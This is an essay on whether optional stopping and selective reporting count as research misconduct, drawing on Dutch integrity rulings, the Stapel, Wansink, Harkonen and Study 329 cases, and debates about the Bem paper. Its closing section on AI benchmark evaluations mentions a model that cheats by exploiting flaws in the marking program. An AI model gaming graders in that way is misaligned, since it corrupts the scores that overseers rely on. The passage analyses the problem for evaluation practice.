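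Rule 2.1 of the older code requires researchers to use statistical methods that meet the methodological standards for their type of data, and to report and justify any selective omission of results. The first duty covers the continuous testing, and the second covers the missing results. The rule doesn't mention stopping, so the committee had to treat a stopping rule as part of a statistical method. That reading is sensible because the p-value depends on the stopping rule.

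VSNU also allowed researchers to depart from a rule if they could explain why, and warned that a departure does not necessarily violate academic integrity. Leiden's committee must have thought this case was serious enough to be a violation. But the older code had no category between a departure and a violation. Lüttke, in *New Code of Conduct in the Netherlands*, lists the distinction between research misconduct and questionable practices among the new features of the 2018 code.

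The phrase "violation of integrity" in the 2020 ruling does not mean that LOWI classified optional stopping as misconduct, because LOWI had no graded scale to apply to research from before October 2018. The phrase is easy to misread because LOWI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) uses "breach of research integrity" only for the top grade, above questionable conduct and minor shortcomings. If a Leiden psychologist did the same thing today, the committee would have to choose a grade, and it could reasonably choose "questionable research practice".

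### Fifteen articles out of fifty-three

The first investigation covered only publications that someone had complained about. The university then asked its committee to examine the rest of the researcher's work. Mare, the university newspaper, reported that the committee started with a list of 174 publications and examined 53. It left out older articles because finding their data would have taken disproportionate effort.

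The committee found manipulation in 15 of the 53 articles. In one, the researcher had excluded 21 people because they "did not show a positive association as a group". In another, she had left out two groups totalling 49 people because their results differed from what she had expected. The committee also found a control group added afterwards, an experiment with half its measurements missing, and an article that reported fewer genetic variations than the team had measured.

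These are clear cases of selective reporting, and they are much easier to judge than the psychologist's four missing measures. Removing people because they don't show the effect makes the data fit the hypothesis whether or not it is true. Where records survived, the committee could also compare an article with its protocol and dataset, much as Chan's team did with clinical trials.

For 27 of the articles, the committee either lacked the information to investigate further or saw no direct reason to do so. Some of those 27 may contain the same faults, so 15 out of 53 is not a reliable measure of how much of her work was manipulated. Researchers who discard their data are also safer from this kind of investigation than those who archive it.

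The committee recommended that journals retract seven of the fifteen articles and at least inform their readers about the other eight. Leiden University (2022) reported that, after authors and journals responded, the committee reassessed five articles and concluded that it had wrongly designated one as fraudulent. It also found that the breach in another article was worse than it had thought, and wanted that article withdrawn too.

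At first the university concealed the titles to protect the co-authors. Pieter Drenth, who had led one of the committees that investigated the psychologist Diederik Stapel, criticised this in Mare's *Fraud experts*, arguing that other scientists need open information to correct the record. One of the whistle-blowers had co-authored six of the fifteen articles and was not allowed to say which. In May 2022 the university published the titles of the seven articles with the most serious faults, partly so that readers would stop suspecting the others.

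The follow-up also did not decide who was to blame. LOWI's *Advies van het Landelijk Orgaan Wetenschappelijke Integriteit* (2023) reports that Leiden's board said it had only wanted to clean up the literature. The fifteen findings therefore concern the articles and are not further verdicts against Colzato. She had told Mare in 2019 that there had been no proper investigation or fair trial. The committee wrote that her reply to the follow-up contained no substantive arguments.

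A journalist then complained about a professor, the last author of several of the articles. The professor replied that junior researchers had collected the data and that Colzato, as principal investigator, was responsible for them. Leiden's committee rejected the complaint as too vague, but LOWI disagreed, noting that the last author of a psychology paper customarily has particular responsibility for the data. It advised the board to decide openly whether to investigate. *Did professor, co-author AND husband know Colzato was committing fraud?* (Kloosterman, 2023) reports that the board again declared the complaint inadmissible. The board could do this because LOWI only advises. Nobody has ruled on what the professor knew or did.

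### Two earlier cases, Stapel and Wansink

Diederik Stapel was a social psychologist at Tilburg University who invented data for dozens of studies. Three committees investigated him and published a joint report in 2012. They had not planned to write about bad statistical methods but kept hearing about them in interviews. Researchers defended these methods by saying that they had learned them in practice and that everyone they met at international conferences used them too.

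*Some statistical dirty laundry*, a post on Mayo's Error Statistics blog, quotes the practices the committees listed. Researchers reran an experiment with small changes and reported only the version that worked. They dropped a third condition that didn't fit the hypothesis, or borrowed a control group from another experiment when their own showed no difference. The committees said that continuing an experiment "until it works as desired" violates one of the most fundamental rules of research, because it keeps the facts from refuting the hypothesis.

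The committees called this "sloppy science" and did not rule that it violated the code of conduct. Lakens quotes a passage in which they mention massaging data and omitting unwelcome observations, which the European Code of the time called minor misdemeanours. The committees considered these "in principle, equally unacceptable" but distinguished them from fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Less than ten years later, Leiden's committee treated an added control group as grounds for correcting or retracting an article.

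Lakens takes the contrast as evidence that norms have changed. He is probably right, but the two inquiries also had different tasks. Leiden's committee was judging a named person, while the Stapel committees were describing a whole research culture and could hardly find people guilty of misconduct when nobody had accused them. The Stapel committees also wrote that some practices in the discipline were undesirable or even incorrect from the perspective of scientific integrity. A researcher accused of optional stopping would therefore be wrong to cite their report as proof of innocence.

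Cornell University went further in the case of Brian Wansink, who studied how people eat. In 2016 Wansink wrote a blog post praising a visiting student who had taken the data from a failed study of an all-you-can-eat pizza buffet and kept analysing them until they yielded publishable results. This work led to four papers, in which other researchers found about 150 inconsistencies in the numbers.

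Cornell reviewed the criticisms of Wansink's work in 2017 and concluded that the errors were not scientific misconduct. After a fuller investigation, it announced in September 2018 that he had committed academic misconduct, citing misreported data, problematic statistical techniques, failure to document and preserve results properly, and inappropriate authorship. Wansink resigned but denied any fraud or intentional misreporting. Times Higher Education counted 15 retracted papers by 2020.

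With the phrase "problematic statistical techniques," Cornell came about as close as any American university has to calling p-hacking misconduct. But Wansink, like the Leiden researcher, faced several charges at once, and Cornell did not say whether the techniques would have been enough without the misreported data and missing records. His case also shows that a finding can depend on how far a university is prepared to look. Cornell cleared him the first time, even though his blog post openly described the search for results and Cornell had read the criticisms of it.

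### Later Dutch opinions

LOWI has since rejected many complaints, often for reasons that would help someone accused of optional stopping or selective reporting. Its *Annual Report 2022* (2023) summarises nineteen opinions, only three of which upheld the petition.

In two opinions about researchers at TU Delft, LOWI thought their shortcomings were too serious to dismiss as errors, and called the researchers careless and, in one instance, culpably careless. But LOWI found no breach of research integrity, because they had not acted intentionally. A psychologist who sincerely believed that extra tests were harmless could use the same defence. The 2018 code lists intent as only one of several considerations, but it seems to have been decisive in this case.

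In a case from Maastricht, LOWI held that research integrity does not, in principle, oblige researchers to publish their research. This makes it hard to accuse anyone of misconduct for leaving a disappointing study unpublished. The duty to do justice to all results obtained would presumably begin once the psychologist publishes something about an experiment, so she would breach it if she published only the result she likes, but not if she published nothing.

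LOWI also rejected a complaint from animal breeders about a study at Utrecht. It said methodological errors and "bad science" are matters for scientific debate. Optional stopping can be bad science, so a complainant would need to explain why it is also misconduct. The best argument is probably that the researchers didn't disclose their stopping rule, since other scientists can't debate a rule they don't know about.

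In another case from 2022, LOWI found that a researcher had carelessly submitted a manuscript and classified this as a minor shortcoming. The university's board refused to follow LOWI's advice because it could not tell which standard LOWI thought the researcher had broken. LOWI explained in 2023 that a complaint is well-founded if the researcher broke any standard, even through a minor shortcoming, so a successful complaint does not necessarily mean that the researcher breached research integrity.

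### A press release as wire fraud

*United States v. Harkonen* is a legal case about selective reporting. Scott Harkonen was a doctor and the chief executive of InterMune, a California drug company. In 2002, InterMune finished a trial of its drug Actimmune in 330 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal disease that scars the lungs. Regulators had approved the drug only for other, rarer conditions, but doctors could still prescribe it for this one, at about $50,000 a year.

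The drug and the placebo did not differ significantly on the primary endpoint, which was how long patients lived without their disease getting worse. Fewer patients died on the drug (16 of 162) than on the placebo (28 of 168), but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.08). Harkonen then had the company's statistician analyse deaths by disease severity. Among patients with mild or moderate disease, 6 of 126 died on the drug and 21 of 128 on the placebo (p = 0.004).

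In the headline of a press release, InterMune announced data "demonstrating survival benefit". In a second line, it said that the drug reduced deaths by 70% in patients with mild to moderate disease. Every number in the release was accurate, and the company admitted that the trial had missed its primary endpoint. InterMune did not say that it had chosen the subgroup after seeing the results.

The headline left out the results for the 76 patients with severe disease, which can be found by subtracting the subgroup from the whole trial. Of these patients, 10 of the 36 on the drug died (28%), compared with 7 of the 40 on the placebo (18%). These numbers are too small to show that the drug harmed anyone. But if the company could pick whichever group looked best, the p-value of 0.004 was misleading because, as with the psychologist's, nobody had adjusted it for the search.

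Federal prosecutors charged Harkonen with misbranding the drug and with wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. In 2009 a jury convicted him of wire fraud and acquitted him of misbranding. Prosecutors wanted a long prison sentence, but the judge gave him three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and fined him $20,000.

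Harkonen appealed, arguing that the First Amendment protects scientific opinion and that reasonable scientists could interpret the data as he had. In 2013 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. It held that the Constitution doesn't protect fraud and that the jury had enough evidence to find the release misleading. It also cited evidence of his intent, including that he had a financial motive, had spoken of slicing the data until he got the results he wanted, and had kept the release from InterMune's clinical staff before publication. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

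The epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman and Timothy Lash supported Harkonen in court, and Steven Goodman, a specialist in medical statistics, defended him too. They argued that a p-value threshold doesn't separate true claims from false ones, and that scientists routinely draw conclusions from secondary outcomes and unplanned analyses. An earlier, much smaller trial had also suggested that the drug might work. They worried that honest researchers would become afraid to interpret their own data if a jury could decide that the word "demonstrating" was too strong.

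That is a good objection to punishing people for overconfident language, but it is a weaker defence of this press release, which didn't say that the company had identified the subgroup after seeing the results. One sentence saying so would have let readers judge how much confidence the subgroup deserved. Thomas Fleming, the statistician who chaired the trial's data monitoring committee, told the company he thought the release was seriously misleading.

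A larger trial later tested the drug in 826 patients with mild to moderate disease, the group in which the headline had claimed a benefit. InterMune stopped it in 2007 after about 15% of patients on the drug and 13% on the placebo had died. The result shows how misleading a selected subgroup can be, though it can't show what Harkonen intended in 2002.

President Trump pardoned Harkonen in January 2021. A pardon forgives the offence and does not mean the court misread the law. But the Ninth Circuit's decision was unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, even within its own region.

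### Study 329

The litigation over Study 329 concerned a company's conduct over many years. In that study, run in the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham (later part of GlaxoSmithKline) gave 275 adolescents the antidepressant paroxetine, an older antidepressant or a placebo. The protocol named two primary and six secondary outcomes, and paroxetine did not do significantly better than placebo on any of them.

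The journal article, published in 2001 with 22 named authors, concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective. Critics who later obtained the company's documents counted at least 27 outcomes that the researchers had tested. Paroxetine had beaten placebo on four, none of which had been in the protocol. Researchers who tested a useless drug on 27 unrelated outcomes would have about a 4% chance of getting at least four false positives. But scales that measure depression are strongly correlated, so four false positives would be less surprising than that figure suggests.

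The article also played down the harms. Eleven of the 93 patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, compared with two of the 87 on placebo. The authors described suicidal thoughts and behaviour as "emotional lability", which few doctors would have recognised as a warning about suicide. In an internal document from 1998, the company had already advised against saying publicly that the drug had not been shown to work, because this would be commercially unacceptable.

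New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud in 2004, accusing it of concealing unfavourable results about paroxetine in children and adolescents. The company denied wrongdoing but settled for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. An integrity committee could not have ordered this, because the agreement covered trials by people in many institutions.

In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to federal charges about three drugs and agreed to pay $3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. One charge was promoting paroxetine for patients under 18, for whom regulators had not approved it. The government alleged that the company had helped prepare, publish and distribute the misleading article about Study 329 as part of that promotion. Another charge was failing to report safety data on a diabetes drug to the regulator.

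No court convicted the company for selective reporting in Study 329. The case ended in a plea, so no jury ruled on the article, and most of the $3 billion concerned other conduct and other drugs. The journal had still not retracted the article in 2015, when independent researchers reanalysed the original data and found that paroxetine was no more effective than placebo and increased harms.

### What courts punish that committees rarely do

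Harkonen's conviction required proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the preponderance standard of an American committee. Yet prosecutors succeeded with conduct that a committee would have had trouble classifying. They had to show that he intended to deceive people, for money, about something that mattered. They didn't have to show that he had falsified anything or departed from accepted practice. Nor did they have to prove that anyone had been cheated, although the 1992 National Academies panel had associated legal fraud with proof of injury.

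American integrity rules don't count honest differences of interpretation as misconduct, and committees usually avoid judging how an author describes accurate data. The jury in the Harkonen case convicted him for such a description after deciding that it was dishonest. Committees also focus on the research record, whereas the jury was judging a headline. The Dutch board LOWI is closer to the courts in this respect, because it treats press releases, newspaper articles and social media posts as research under the code, though it gives researchers more freedom in them than in journals.

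Courts can also punish an organisation. The article on Study 329 had 22 authors, and a university committee could have examined only the work of its own employees. The two legal cases dealt with the company that paid for the trial, held the data and sold the drug. Both ended in large payments or new duties to disclose.

But this branch of the law applies only when money is at stake. Wire fraud would not cover the heart-rate paper if the psychologist gained nothing from it except a publication. It might if she used the result to sell a course in breathing exercises and prosecutors could prove that she meant to deceive her customers. The antidepressant and lung-disease cases reached court because companies stood to earn a great deal from misleading doctors and investors. Academics whose selective reporting misleads only other academics will rarely be taken to court, though an integrity committee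 may investigate them.

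## Arguments for and against calling it misconduct

Codes of conduct differ in how they treat omitted results, and few rulings deal with optional stopping or selective reporting alone. A university rewriting its rules therefore has to decide for itself whether either practice should count as misconduct.

### Deception by omission

Suppose the breathing exercises do nothing. If the psychologist had altered her heart-rate readings until the exercise group looked calmer, that would be falsification under every code. Instead, she measured five things honestly and published only the one that came out positive by chance. Readers of either paper would believe that a fair test had shown an effect, and in both cases she would be withholding information that would change their minds. If falsification is wrong because it deceives people, her omission seems wrong for the same reason.

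One reply is that falsification is a worse breach of trust, because readers expect some omissions but never invented numbers. Genuine data also keep some value, because other researchers can pool them with their own, while altered data are useless. These are fair reasons to punish falsification more heavily, but they don't excuse selective reporting. Readers expect an author to leave out trivial details, not four disappointing outcomes, and pooling only the favourable data makes the combined result too favourable.

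The psychologist misleads readers less in her seventy-student paper than in her heart-rate paper, because she reports every student and every mark and hides only how she decided to stop. If she would have given up at a hundred students, her false-positive rate was about 13%, compared with 23% when she chose the best of five unrelated measures. Readers would assume 5% in both cases. Since the two papers differ in degree, anyone who condemns the heart-rate paper as deceptive can't treat the hidden stopping rule as innocent.

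### The harm of unreported research

Iain Chalmers, a British specialist in research on pregnancy and birth, thought failing to report research could be worse than falsifying it. In *Underreporting Research Is Scientific Misconduct*, Chalmers (1990) described a trial that doctors in Harare, Zimbabwe, ran in 1977. Hospitals had long admitted women with uncomplicated twin pregnancies for bed rest, hoping to prevent early births. The Harare doctors were short of beds, so they tested the policy, and a first analysis suggested that it made early births more common. They abandoned the policy but did not publish the trial. Seven years later, two visitors found the data and helped publish them in *The Lancet*. In the meantime, doctors elsewhere had kept using hospital beds for a treatment that may have been harmful.

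Nobody in Harare falsified anything or, as far as Chalmers reports, meant to mislead anyone. He still regarded such failures to report results as misconduct, because they can lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment and are unjust to the patients who took part. He thought selective underreporting was almost certainly more common than falsification and more likely to harm patients. He argued that other researchers could expose a falsified result by repeating the study, but had no such protection against unreported results.

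That contrast is weaker now than it was in 1990. Trial registries, which Chalmers recommended in the same article, can reveal that a trial was never published, and researchers have also used replication to discredit selectively reported findings. But replication works only if researchers publish failed replications, so it depends on the full reporting that Chalmers wanted.

Experts on clinical trials later gave his argument some support. Al-Marzouki, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of scientific misconduct on the results of clinical trials*, asked a panel of experts to suggest kinds of misconduct, then rate how likely each was to occur and to distort a trial's results. The experts could revise their ratings after seeing the group's. Al-Marzouki's doctoral thesis, *A statistical investigation of fraud and misconduct in clinical trials*, gives the final percentages, some of which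 are below.

| Practice | Experts who thought it likely to distort results | Experts who thought it likely to occur |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating data | 92% | 0% |
| Altering the analysis until a result is significant | 100% | 8% |
| Selective reporting based on p-values | 92% | 80% |
| Not publishing negative or detrimental studies | 88% | 68% |
| Selective reporting of outcomes in the abstract | 56% | 76% |

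The experts were probably right that selective reporting is common. Al-Marzouki checked 30 published trials against protocols that *The Lancet* had accepted, and found that 37% had at least one unreported primary outcome and 87% had at least one unreported secondary outcome.

The survey is weaker evidence about misconduct. Only 25 experts completed the final round. The researchers had also asked the experts for examples of misconduct, so every practice on the list was already labeled that way. The experts rated how common and how damaging each practice was, not how much blame it deserved.

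The total harm a practice causes is a poor guide to what one researcher deserves. In an American survey that Al-Marzouki cites, 0.3% of scientists admitted to falsifying or "cooking" data, and 15.3% admitted to dropping observations on a gut feeling. Because about fifty times as many people do it, dropping observations could cause more total harm even if each person did only a twentieth as much damage. That would justify stricter rules from funders and journals. But a misconduct committee judges one researcher at a time, and she isn't responsible for the harm others cause.

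Harm should count against her if her own omission was dangerous, as it was in Harare. In *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research*, Dickersin and Chalmers (2010) went further and called under-reporting in any field "misconduct", on the grounds that it delays discovery. Their view is harder to accept, because a delay in learning that breathing exercises don't work may waste a few minutes of each student's time, and the Dutch integrity board LOWI has held that researchers have no general duty to publish.

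### What researchers should know by now

Lakens said he was unaware of the problem with optional stopping when he was a doctoral student in the 2000s. Psychologists have since debated it publicly for more than a decade. According to Replication Index, Ulrich Schimmack's blog, "ignorance is no longer a credible defense", especially for authors who advertise their preregistration and open data. Such authors are asking readers to trust them because they know the rules.

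The reforms have not reached everyone. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) claimed only that their 2011 simulation paper was required reading in "at least a few" methods courses. A few journals, notably *Psychological Science* and *Social Psychological and Personality Science*, had begun to require the kind of disclosure they proposed. Authors who publish in those journals have little excuse, but researchers in other fields may never have heard the warning.

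Schimmack doubts that ignorance was a good excuse even before 2011. In Replication Index's *Questionable Research Practices*, he points out that leaving out failed studies was already one of the practices psychologists most often admitted to. Those admissions don't show that psychologists knew it was wrong. His better evidence is the social psychologist Daryl Bem's advice to graduate students, which Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) quotes: "The integrity of the scientific enterprise requires the reporting of disconfirming results."

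Ignorance is a better excuse for optional stopping than for selective reporting. A researcher doesn't need statistical training to see that readers would want to know about four failed outcomes. It is much less obvious that testing the same students four times makes the last p-value misleading, and she could easily think she was just being careful.

### Common practice and the Bem paper

Bem himself became the subject of a dispute about whether common practice is a defence. In 2011 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published nine of his experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, which seemed to show that future events can affect people's present behaviour. Eight gave a significant result. Another team then ran seven studies with 3,289 participants and found no significant effect.

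Schimmack obtained Bem's data and called for a retraction. Eight of the ten tests were significant for the first fifty participants in each experiment, but none were for the next fifty. He thinks Bem started many small experiments, dropped those that looked unpromising and continued the rest, so that lucky early results made the finished studies significant. Bem had told a journalist that he would abandon an experiment that "just wasn't going anywhere" and restart it with changes, and that he hadn't kept close track of the ones he discarded. If Schimmack is right, Bem combined optional stopping with selective reporting.

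Bem replied that he and his colleagues had analysed 69 replications by independent researchers in 2015 and considered them successful overall. One of Schimmack's readers calculated that Schimmack's explanation would require an implausible amount of discarded data. Nobody can be sure exactly how Bem got his results, but a later collaboration between believers and sceptics found no evidence of a real effect.

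The journal's editor, Shinobu Kitayama, refused to retract the paper because the practices were widespread in social psychology at the time and researchers did not treat them as clear violations, according to a Replication Index account by the man who had requested the retraction. The reason is still a serious one, since it seems unfair to condemn Bem under a rule that his field did not apply to anyone else. John and colleagues had suggested that some of these practices "may constitute the de facto scientific norm". Craig, Cox and colleagues, in *Using retracted journal articles in psychology to understand research misconduct*, recount a finding from the Stapel investigation that reviewers and editors had pressed many of his co-authors to leave out analyses that didn't give the expected results. An author who obeyed could reasonably feel wronged if a committee later punished her for it.

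One could argue that a universal practice deceives nobody. If every psychologist knows that papers describe only the experiments that worked, they can discount what they read. But they can't tell how much to discount, because a paper that omits one experiment looks the same as one that omits twenty. Doctors, journalists and students outside the field may not know about the practice.

Common practice therefore gives researchers a partial excuse for what they did before their field changed its standards. It doesn't make their papers more reliable, and the excuse weakens with each year of reform.

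### Researchers who fool themselves

The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to treating these problems as moral failings. After Brian Wansink resigned from Cornell, Gelman wrote that "lots of bad work is being done by good people" in *(People are missing the point on Wansink, so) what's the lesson*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. He expects that if the focus is on misdeeds, critics who point out an honest researcher's statistical error will seem to accuse her of cheating, and researchers who know they aren't cheating will assume that their work is fine.

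Gelman's main example is what he calls the garden of forking paths. A researcher may run only one analysis, chosen after she has seen the data, and sincerely believe that she wasn't looking for significance. If the data had come out differently, she would have found a different analysis just as natural, so her chance of a false positive is well above 5%. She hasn't hidden any analyses, because she ran only one.

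Commenters on his post raised the possibility of wilful blindness. One wrote in the voice of a researcher who avoids learning statistics because it would make publishing harder. Another compared this to a mechanic who doesn't read the repair manual so that he can charge for more hours. Both would deserve blame, but a committee would struggle to tell a researcher who avoided learning statistics from one who never had the chance.

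Gelman's argument is convincing about forking paths but less so about the psychologist. She may not understand why running four tests is a problem, but she knows that she ran them and that she measured anxiety and sleep. If a rule required her to report these facts, she would only need to be honest about what she did, and readers could work out what it meant for the p-value.

Such a rule would also make intent easier to prove. If the journal made the researcher sign a statement that she had followed it, a committee would only need to determine whether she knew the statement was false.

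### The boundary with exploration

Rules against selective reporting could discourage legitimate exploration. Gelman rejects the idea that a good study always tests a single hypothesis fixed in advance. He says that in a field such as eating behaviour, theories are vague and researchers can learn from their data. If the psychologist notices an unexpected pattern in her students' sleep, she ought to follow it up.

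A researcher who finds a pattern while exploring her data can tell readers so, but it is unclear how much of the search she has to describe. In an afternoon she might draw thirty graphs, glance at most of them for a few seconds and fit a dozen models that she never looks at again. No one could write a complete account of this, so a misconduct committee could find something missing from almost any paper.

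But measures, experimental groups, completed studies and planned or unplanned looks at the data are much easier to count. A code could make it an offence to conceal any of these and leave the informal search through analyses to reviewers and better training. Some p-hacking would go unpunished, but researchers would know what they had to disclose.

Pilot studies would remain a problem, since calling a failed test a pilot doesn't justify leaving it out. In his 2011 paper, Bem said he had tried and discarded many procedures during pilot testing, and he asked how much of this a researcher should report. He then listed three sets of omitted findings, only one of which was a separate experiment.

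### Unequal punishment and fear

Very few of the researchers who use these practices will face a committee. The Leiden researcher faced one because colleagues reported several kinds of wrongdoing, and Wansink drew attention by describing his methods in a blog post. Others who did the same thing without drawing attention kept their jobs. One of Schimmack's readers, a semi-retired physician, similarly argued that retracting Bem's paper first would look like picking on parapsychology and would let mainstream psychologists avoid seeing themselves as part of the problem.

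Unequal enforcement is a problem for any rule that people can break in private, including the rule against fabrication. Universities could reduce it by auditing a random sample of papers instead of waiting for complaints. Until they do, luck will largely decide who is punished, which is a good reason to keep penalties for a first offence modest.

More worryingly, the threat of punishment could make researchers hide more. If admitting to four looks at the data could end the psychologist's career, she might keep quiet and delete the output. Punishing the concealment and not the looks would solve this for new papers, because disclosure would protect her. It wouldn't help with old papers, where disclosure means confessing that she misled readers. For those, a university could promise not to open a misconduct case against authors who correct such omissions before anyone complains. The promise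 should exclude fabrication, so that people who invented data can't avoid punishment by issuing a correction.

### What surveys can tell a committee

Researchers distinguish optional stopping and selective reporting from fabrication. In *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct*, a survey of UK academics in the biological sciences, respondents ranked fabrication as the most serious of five kinds of misbehaviour. Only 187 people took part, and about half of them completed the questionnaire. The ranking also doesn't show which practices count as misconduct, since someone can think fabrication is worse than selective reporting and still want to call both misconduct.

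Bouter, Tijdink and colleagues (2016), in *Ranking major and minor research misbehaviors*, surveyed people who had attended World Conferences on Research Integrity and who probably take these matters more seriously than most of their colleagues. The Embassy of Good Science's *Questionable Research Practices in Analysis and Reporting* reproduces the survey's 26 items on analysis and reporting. Five of them, including running analyses that are not in the protocol, specify that the researcher acted "without disclosure". The integrity experts who wrote the list evidently objected to leaving such analyses undisclosed rather than to running them.

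Another item groups together selectively deleting data after a first analysis, modifying data, and adding fabricated data. A respondent who thinks fabrication is terrible but deletion is forgivable cannot rate them separately, so a high rank for the item would not show that researchers regard the two as equally bad.

Research participants have an interest too, if Chalmers was right that omission wrongs them. Bottesini and Vazire (2019), in *Do Participants Care If We p-Hack Their Data?*, proposed asking participants immediately after a study how they would feel if its researchers used questionable practices to publish it. This is better than asking in the abstract, because people are judging what might happen to data they have just provided. But the proposed participants were undergraduates and online workers, who risk far less than patients in a drug trial, so the survey can't show how patients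 would feel.

### Grading by disclosure, knowledge and consequences

Many people who work on research integrity reject a simple choice between misconduct and innocence. Project Syndicate's *Publish or Perish* describes a scale by two Norwegian researchers that runs from honest error to intentional fraud, with publication bias about halfway, but argues that failure to publish belongs much closer to fraud because of the deaths it has caused. One scale can't measure both intent and harm, because an omission can have terrible consequences without any intention to deceive, as in Harare, and a lie can do almost no damage.

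A committee could instead ask separately what the researcher disclosed, what she knew, and what harm she could have foreseen. Judging her by foreseeable harm is fairer than judging her by actual harm, which depends partly on who happens to read the paper. Under this approach, a professor who concealed a drug's side effects after a colleague warned him would have committed misconduct, even if every number he published was accurate.

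Disclosure is the most useful of these criteria, but it is not always clear whether someone has met it. Suppose the psychologist describes her four looks at the data in an online supplement, but writes in the abstract only that the exercises improved the marks of seventy students (p = 0.04). If disclosure anywhere is enough, she has met the criterion, but so has any author who hides an awkward fact in a file that few people open. If the abstract has to contain everything a reader needs, almost no author would meet the criterion.

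A sensible committee would probably find that she disclosed the rule badly but did not conceal it. The editor and reviewers could read the supplement, and people don't usually send reviewers something they want to hide. The journal could correct the abstract by adding "after four unadjusted tests". The experts in the clinical-trials survey also thought selective abstracts were less likely to distort results than selection by p-value (56% against 92%).

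The verdict should change if the abstract says that she had planned on seventy students, because the supplement would then show that she lied. It should also change if someone pointed out the problem and she refused to correct it. If the study were a drug trial, leaving out the four tests would be a more serious fault, because she should expect some doctors to act on the abstract alone.

### Responsibility beyond the researcher

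Chalmers gave principal investigators the main responsibility for reporting a trial, but he also wanted heads of department to make sure that a full report reached a journal, even if the investigator's contract had ended. He thought funders should make publication a condition of their grants. He wrote that ethics committees are "only doing half their job" if they approve a study and never check whether its results were published. He also thought editors should accept or reject a study based on its design and execution, regardless of its results.

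These duties address causes that a misconduct finding doesn't. If an editor tells the psychologist to cut three measures because they spoil the story, punishing only her won't stop the editor from telling the next author the same thing. Poor supervision is another cause. In *Researchers' perceptions of research misbehaviours*, academics in Amsterdam rated how often they had seen various misbehaviours in the previous three years, and their average rating for inadequate supervision of junior colleagues corresponded to once or twice. A university that tolerates this is partly to blame for what its students don't know. But shared responsibility shouldn't excuse everyone, and an experienced author who knowingly signs a false statement is still responsible for it.

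Journals can also correct the record without deciding whether anyone committed misconduct. The reason Kitayama reportedly gave for keeping Bem's paper was mainly a reason not to blame Bem. Schimmack wanted to stop people citing the experiments as evidence, which some researchers were still doing in 2017. Historians of psychology could still cite the paper after a retraction, since journals normally keep retracted articles available.

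Many authors would nevertheless see a retraction as an accusation. Craig and colleagues examined 160 retracted psychology articles and found that fabricated data was the main reason for retraction, so an author's peers might assume that the author had fabricated data. Retracting papers consistently would also be difficult. Schimmack cites an estimate that retracting every paper with signs of selective reporting would remove at least 80% of the articles in *Psychological Science*, and he agrees that this would be excessive.

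For most of those papers, a journal could publish a note in which the authors list any unreported measures and studies and explain how they decided when to stop collecting data. Journals would then retract only papers whose main conclusion no longer has credible support, which is a strong argument for retracting Bem's. The journal could explain in the retraction notice that he discarded an unknown number of experiments and that larger studies failed to find the effect, without accusing him of dishonesty.

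## Stopping and selection in AI capability evaluations

A company that tests its own AI system can do most of what the psychologist did, and more easily. She had to recruit ten more students before she could look at her result again, whereas a developer can rerun the test. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do and often produces a single score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks. The score depends on many choices that readers rarely see. Some are ordinary engineering, while others would count as selective reporting in a psychology paper.

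### How a benchmark score is produced

Suppose a developer tests a language model on 200 questions. Training usually produces several versions of the model, so the developer picks one and writes a prompt telling it how to answer. The model runs inside a harness, the software that provides its tools and memory and sets its number of attempts. Its answers are partly random and can change with the random seed, the number that starts the random process. A person or a program scores the answers. The developer then publishes the average score, usually next to a baseline such as the score of an older or rival model.

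The number of attempts can greatly change the score. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and gets ten independent attempts at each, it will answer 99.99% of the questions correctly at least once. Counting a question as solved after any success makes sense if users can easily recognise the right answer, for example by running a program to see if it works. But comparing that score with a rival's single-attempt score would be misleading. Running the whole test ten times and publishing the best run is a different practice, and it gives a score of only about 65%.

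The developer also has to decide how to score a model that cheats, such as by exploiting a flaw in the marking program. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the developer drops those 20 tasks. Dropping them is like analysing a drug trial without the patients who stopped taking the drug. The developer could defend any of these scores by stating the rule behind it, but could not defend calculating all three and publishing only the highest.

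### Comparing benchmark choices with research practices

Most of the developer's choices have a counterpart in the earlier examples, though the comparison is never exact.

| Developer's choice | Similar research practice | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Reporting the best of several outcomes | The developer can release the best version, so users benefit from the choice |
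| Prompt or harness | Trying several analyses | A better set-up can make the system more capable |
| Number of attempts | Repeating a measurement until one reading suits | Extra attempts are useful if users can tell which answer is right |
| Random seed | Repeating a study and reporting the run that worked | A lucky seed in training can produce a better model, though a lucky seed in testing cannot |
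| Subset of tasks | Dropping outcomes or participants | Some tasks are faulty or too expensive to run |
| Baseline | Choosing a weak control group | The developer may be unable to test a rival's model in the same way |
| When to stop testing | Optional stopping | A fixed set of questions has a natural end |

The biggest difference is that a developer is trying to build something, and picking the best of ten model versions may lead to a better product. The psychologist's choice of heart rate out of five measures did nothing to improve the breathing exercises.

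Machine-learning researchers normally compare versions of a model on development data, a set of questions kept for this purpose, and then test the winner once on questions that played no part in the choice. Trying a hundred versions on development data is acceptable. But if the developer tries them all on the final test and reports the best score as though it came from a single try, readers will overestimate the model.

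A counterpart to optional stopping is harder to find, because a developer usually runs every question in the set. But the developer can still decide when to stop repeating the test. Suppose a rival has published a score of 64%, and the developer's model has a true accuracy of 60%. One run of 200 questions has about an 11% chance of beating that score, and ten runs have nearly a 70% chance of beating it at least once. A developer who stops at the first success and publishes only that run has combined optional stopping with selective reporting.

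If the developer instead published the average of all its runs, it would still be stopping optionally, but the average would probably never pass 64%, because it would settle near 60% as runs accumulated. Most of the exaggeration therefore comes from hiding the failed runs. A developer who wants to stop early to save money can use a sequential design.

### The best of ten equal models

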